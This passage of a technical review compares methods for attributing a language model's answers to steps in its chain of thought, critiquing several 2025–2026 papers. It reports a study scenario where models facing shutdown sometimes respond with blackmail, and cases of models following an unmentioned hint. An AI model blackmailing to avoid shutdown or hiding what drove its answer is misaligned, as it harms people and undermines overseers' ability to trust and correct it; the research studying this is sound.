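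IG clearly adds information beyond the size of the edit, but the way the researchers chose the edits makes a fairly high correlation easy to reach. If the top five edits all had positive scores and the five largest effects, but the order within each group of five were random, the average rank correlation would still be about 0.76. The results therefore suggest that IG can separate large effects from small ones, but they give little evidence about whether it ranks the most important edits correctly.

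The correlation was lower when the researchers included every edit in ten random responses for each model, probably because of noise among the low-scoring edits. The paper gives no figure for the drop.

The high scores were often on surprising tokens. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents were in the top 5% of scores for their response, along with many line breaks and words from the question. The researchers tested this pattern in the original models by activation patching. Swapping the activations at the question and at filler tokens, such as indents and line breaks, between the two versions of the prompt closed 16.2% of the gap in next-token probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Patching the question, the filler tokens or both closed 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as patching the same number of random tokens.

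The blank space carried part of the suggestion's influence, so a heat map that shades it can be correct even though it looks like a mistake. Most of the influence lay elsewhere, however, and the trained edits did not close the whole gap either. For DeepSeek, they closed only 47.8% of it, so the IG scores explain less than half of the suggestion's effect.

### Removing steps from a fixed chain

Researchers can also ask which written steps matter to later ones. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three versions of this question. The first concerns the model's internal mechanisms, the second the range of chains the model might write, and the third the dependence between steps in one particular chain. Their method, AttriCoT, addresses the third.

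AttriCoT removes one sentence or step at a time from the prompt or the chain, measures how the average log-probability per token changes for every later step, and fits a linear model to the results. By default, the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, so each coefficient is exactly the drop caused by removing that step. AttriCoT is therefore occlusion applied to steps, with every later step as a separate target. It takes about one forward pass per step.

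Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets by removing up to 20% of the highest-ranked earlier steps. It beat the closest existing method, which masks sentences and compares whole next-token distributions, in 19 of the 20 model-dataset combinations. The test favours AttriCoT because it removes steps and measures log-probability the same way AttriCoT does. The models were also poor at ranking their own steps, which is a more informative result. On school arithmetic, AttriCoT scored 231 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Llama, while the model's own rankings scored 89, or 107 when the prompt included an example.

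The scores also suggest that models return to the prompt late in their reasoning. The prompt's importance relative to earlier written steps was high at the start, fell, and then rose again, usually peaking between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models may be checking a newly reached answer against the question, but they have not yet tested this.

### Where in the chain the answer settles

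In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put errors into reasoning steps instead of removing the steps. For example, they change "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". They then cut off the rest of the chain and measure the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest logit of any wrong answer. If the gap falls from 4 to 1, the step's score is 75%. A negative score means the gap grew.

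| Model | Logic puzzles | School arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5% | 61.5% |

Gemma answered 99% of the logic puzzles correctly. Its score of −52.5% means that changes to its written reasoning had a large effect, though in an unexpected direction. The score would be close to zero if the model had ignored that reasoning, so the result counts against Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning was a justification added after the fact.

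The paper also reports a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain, after which steps contribute little. But in its own table, the most influential step comes between 62% and 100% of the way through, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall between 70% and 85%. The researchers acknowledge that cutting off the chain makes the scores hard to interpret, because a low score for a step could mean that the model didn't rely on it or that the earlier steps were already enough.

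In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped newer reasoning models after each sentence of the chain without adding errors, forced them to answer and recorded their confidence. They kept only chains that made a substantial difference to the answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled at a single sentence. This happened 43% to 68% of the way through the chain, depending on the task. In a Gemma 4 model, it often happened after only 13% to 23% of the chain.

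After the answer settled, the models often wrote sentences that appeared to question or recheck it. To test whether this later text affected the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before it settled, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after that point. When they changed half of the later numbers, it stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so the later text can still affect the answer, though it normally doesn't change it.

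### Resampling a step

Deleting a step from a finished chain of reasoning leaves the later text in place. If we delete "The Mask of Fu Manchu came out in 1932", the next sentence still contains the statement that 1932 is earlier than 2003. The answer may not change, even though the deleted sentence led to that statement.

Resampling lets the model write a different sentence in place of a reasoning step and continue from there to a new answer. Repeating this many times gives two sets of answers, one with the original step and one without it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measures the step's importance by how much the distribution of answers differs between the two sets.

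The model may still write the missing content later. For example, after losing the sentence about 1932, it could look up the date again in the passage. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the content returns, and count how many attempts it takes to keep it out. They then measure importance using only chains in which the content never reappears. These chains may differ in other ways, though. One that never mentions 1932 may rely on "pre-Code" instead, so the importance score would reflect both the missing date and the change of approach.

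They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and sometimes responds with blackmail. The four models they tested often wrote sentences about protecting themselves, but these were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that stated a plan of action had more effect.

Resampling also keeps the text natural for the model. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail, 24.5% of them had no effect on the text that immediately followed, compared with 11.4% of sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated itself. The handwritten sentences also changed the final decision much less. A small effect from an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

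The difference between deletion and resampling is greatest at the end of a chain. In a separate experiment on job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but resampling it had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already determined the outcome. Occlusion could give the sentence a high score, since the final answer may copy it.

Resampling takes far more computation than occlusion. For a chain of 50 sentences, resampling with 100 continuations per sentence requires generating 5,000 continuations, while occlusion requires 51 forward passes.

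### Faithful scores and faithful text

Saliency scores can be faithful to a model even when its written reasoning is not, and vice versa. Suppose a user adds, "My friend says it was Blind Shaft", and the model gives that answer without mentioning the friend in its reasoning. The written reasoning has left out a cause of the answer, but a high score for "friend" could still be accurate. Conversely, the written reasoning might correctly describe the comparison of dates while IG gives most of its weight to the first few tokens.

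Written reasoning leaves out some causes of a model's answer. In the study of ethical disputes, a manual search found mentions of the user's suggestion in only 4 of Gemma's 500 responses and 113 of DeepSeek's, although it may have missed some. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes several ways to test written reasoning, such as adding mistakes or paraphrasing steps, and notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

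Changing a chain of thought often changes the model's answer, so the text can influence the model even when it is an incomplete explanation. Madsen and colleagues argue that chains of thought fail their agreement condition because the text is not coupled to the computation, but that is too strong as a general claim.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how both can be true. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint suggesting a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 chains of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of each chain and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently biased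 many small choices throughout the reasoning.

This case is difficult for saliency scores because masking the hint once the chain is complete may barely change the answer, since the biased text remains in the chain. CAGE could in principle trace the hint's influence back through the chain. These questions would be a good test of CAGE because the researchers know that the hint makes the wrong answer more likely.
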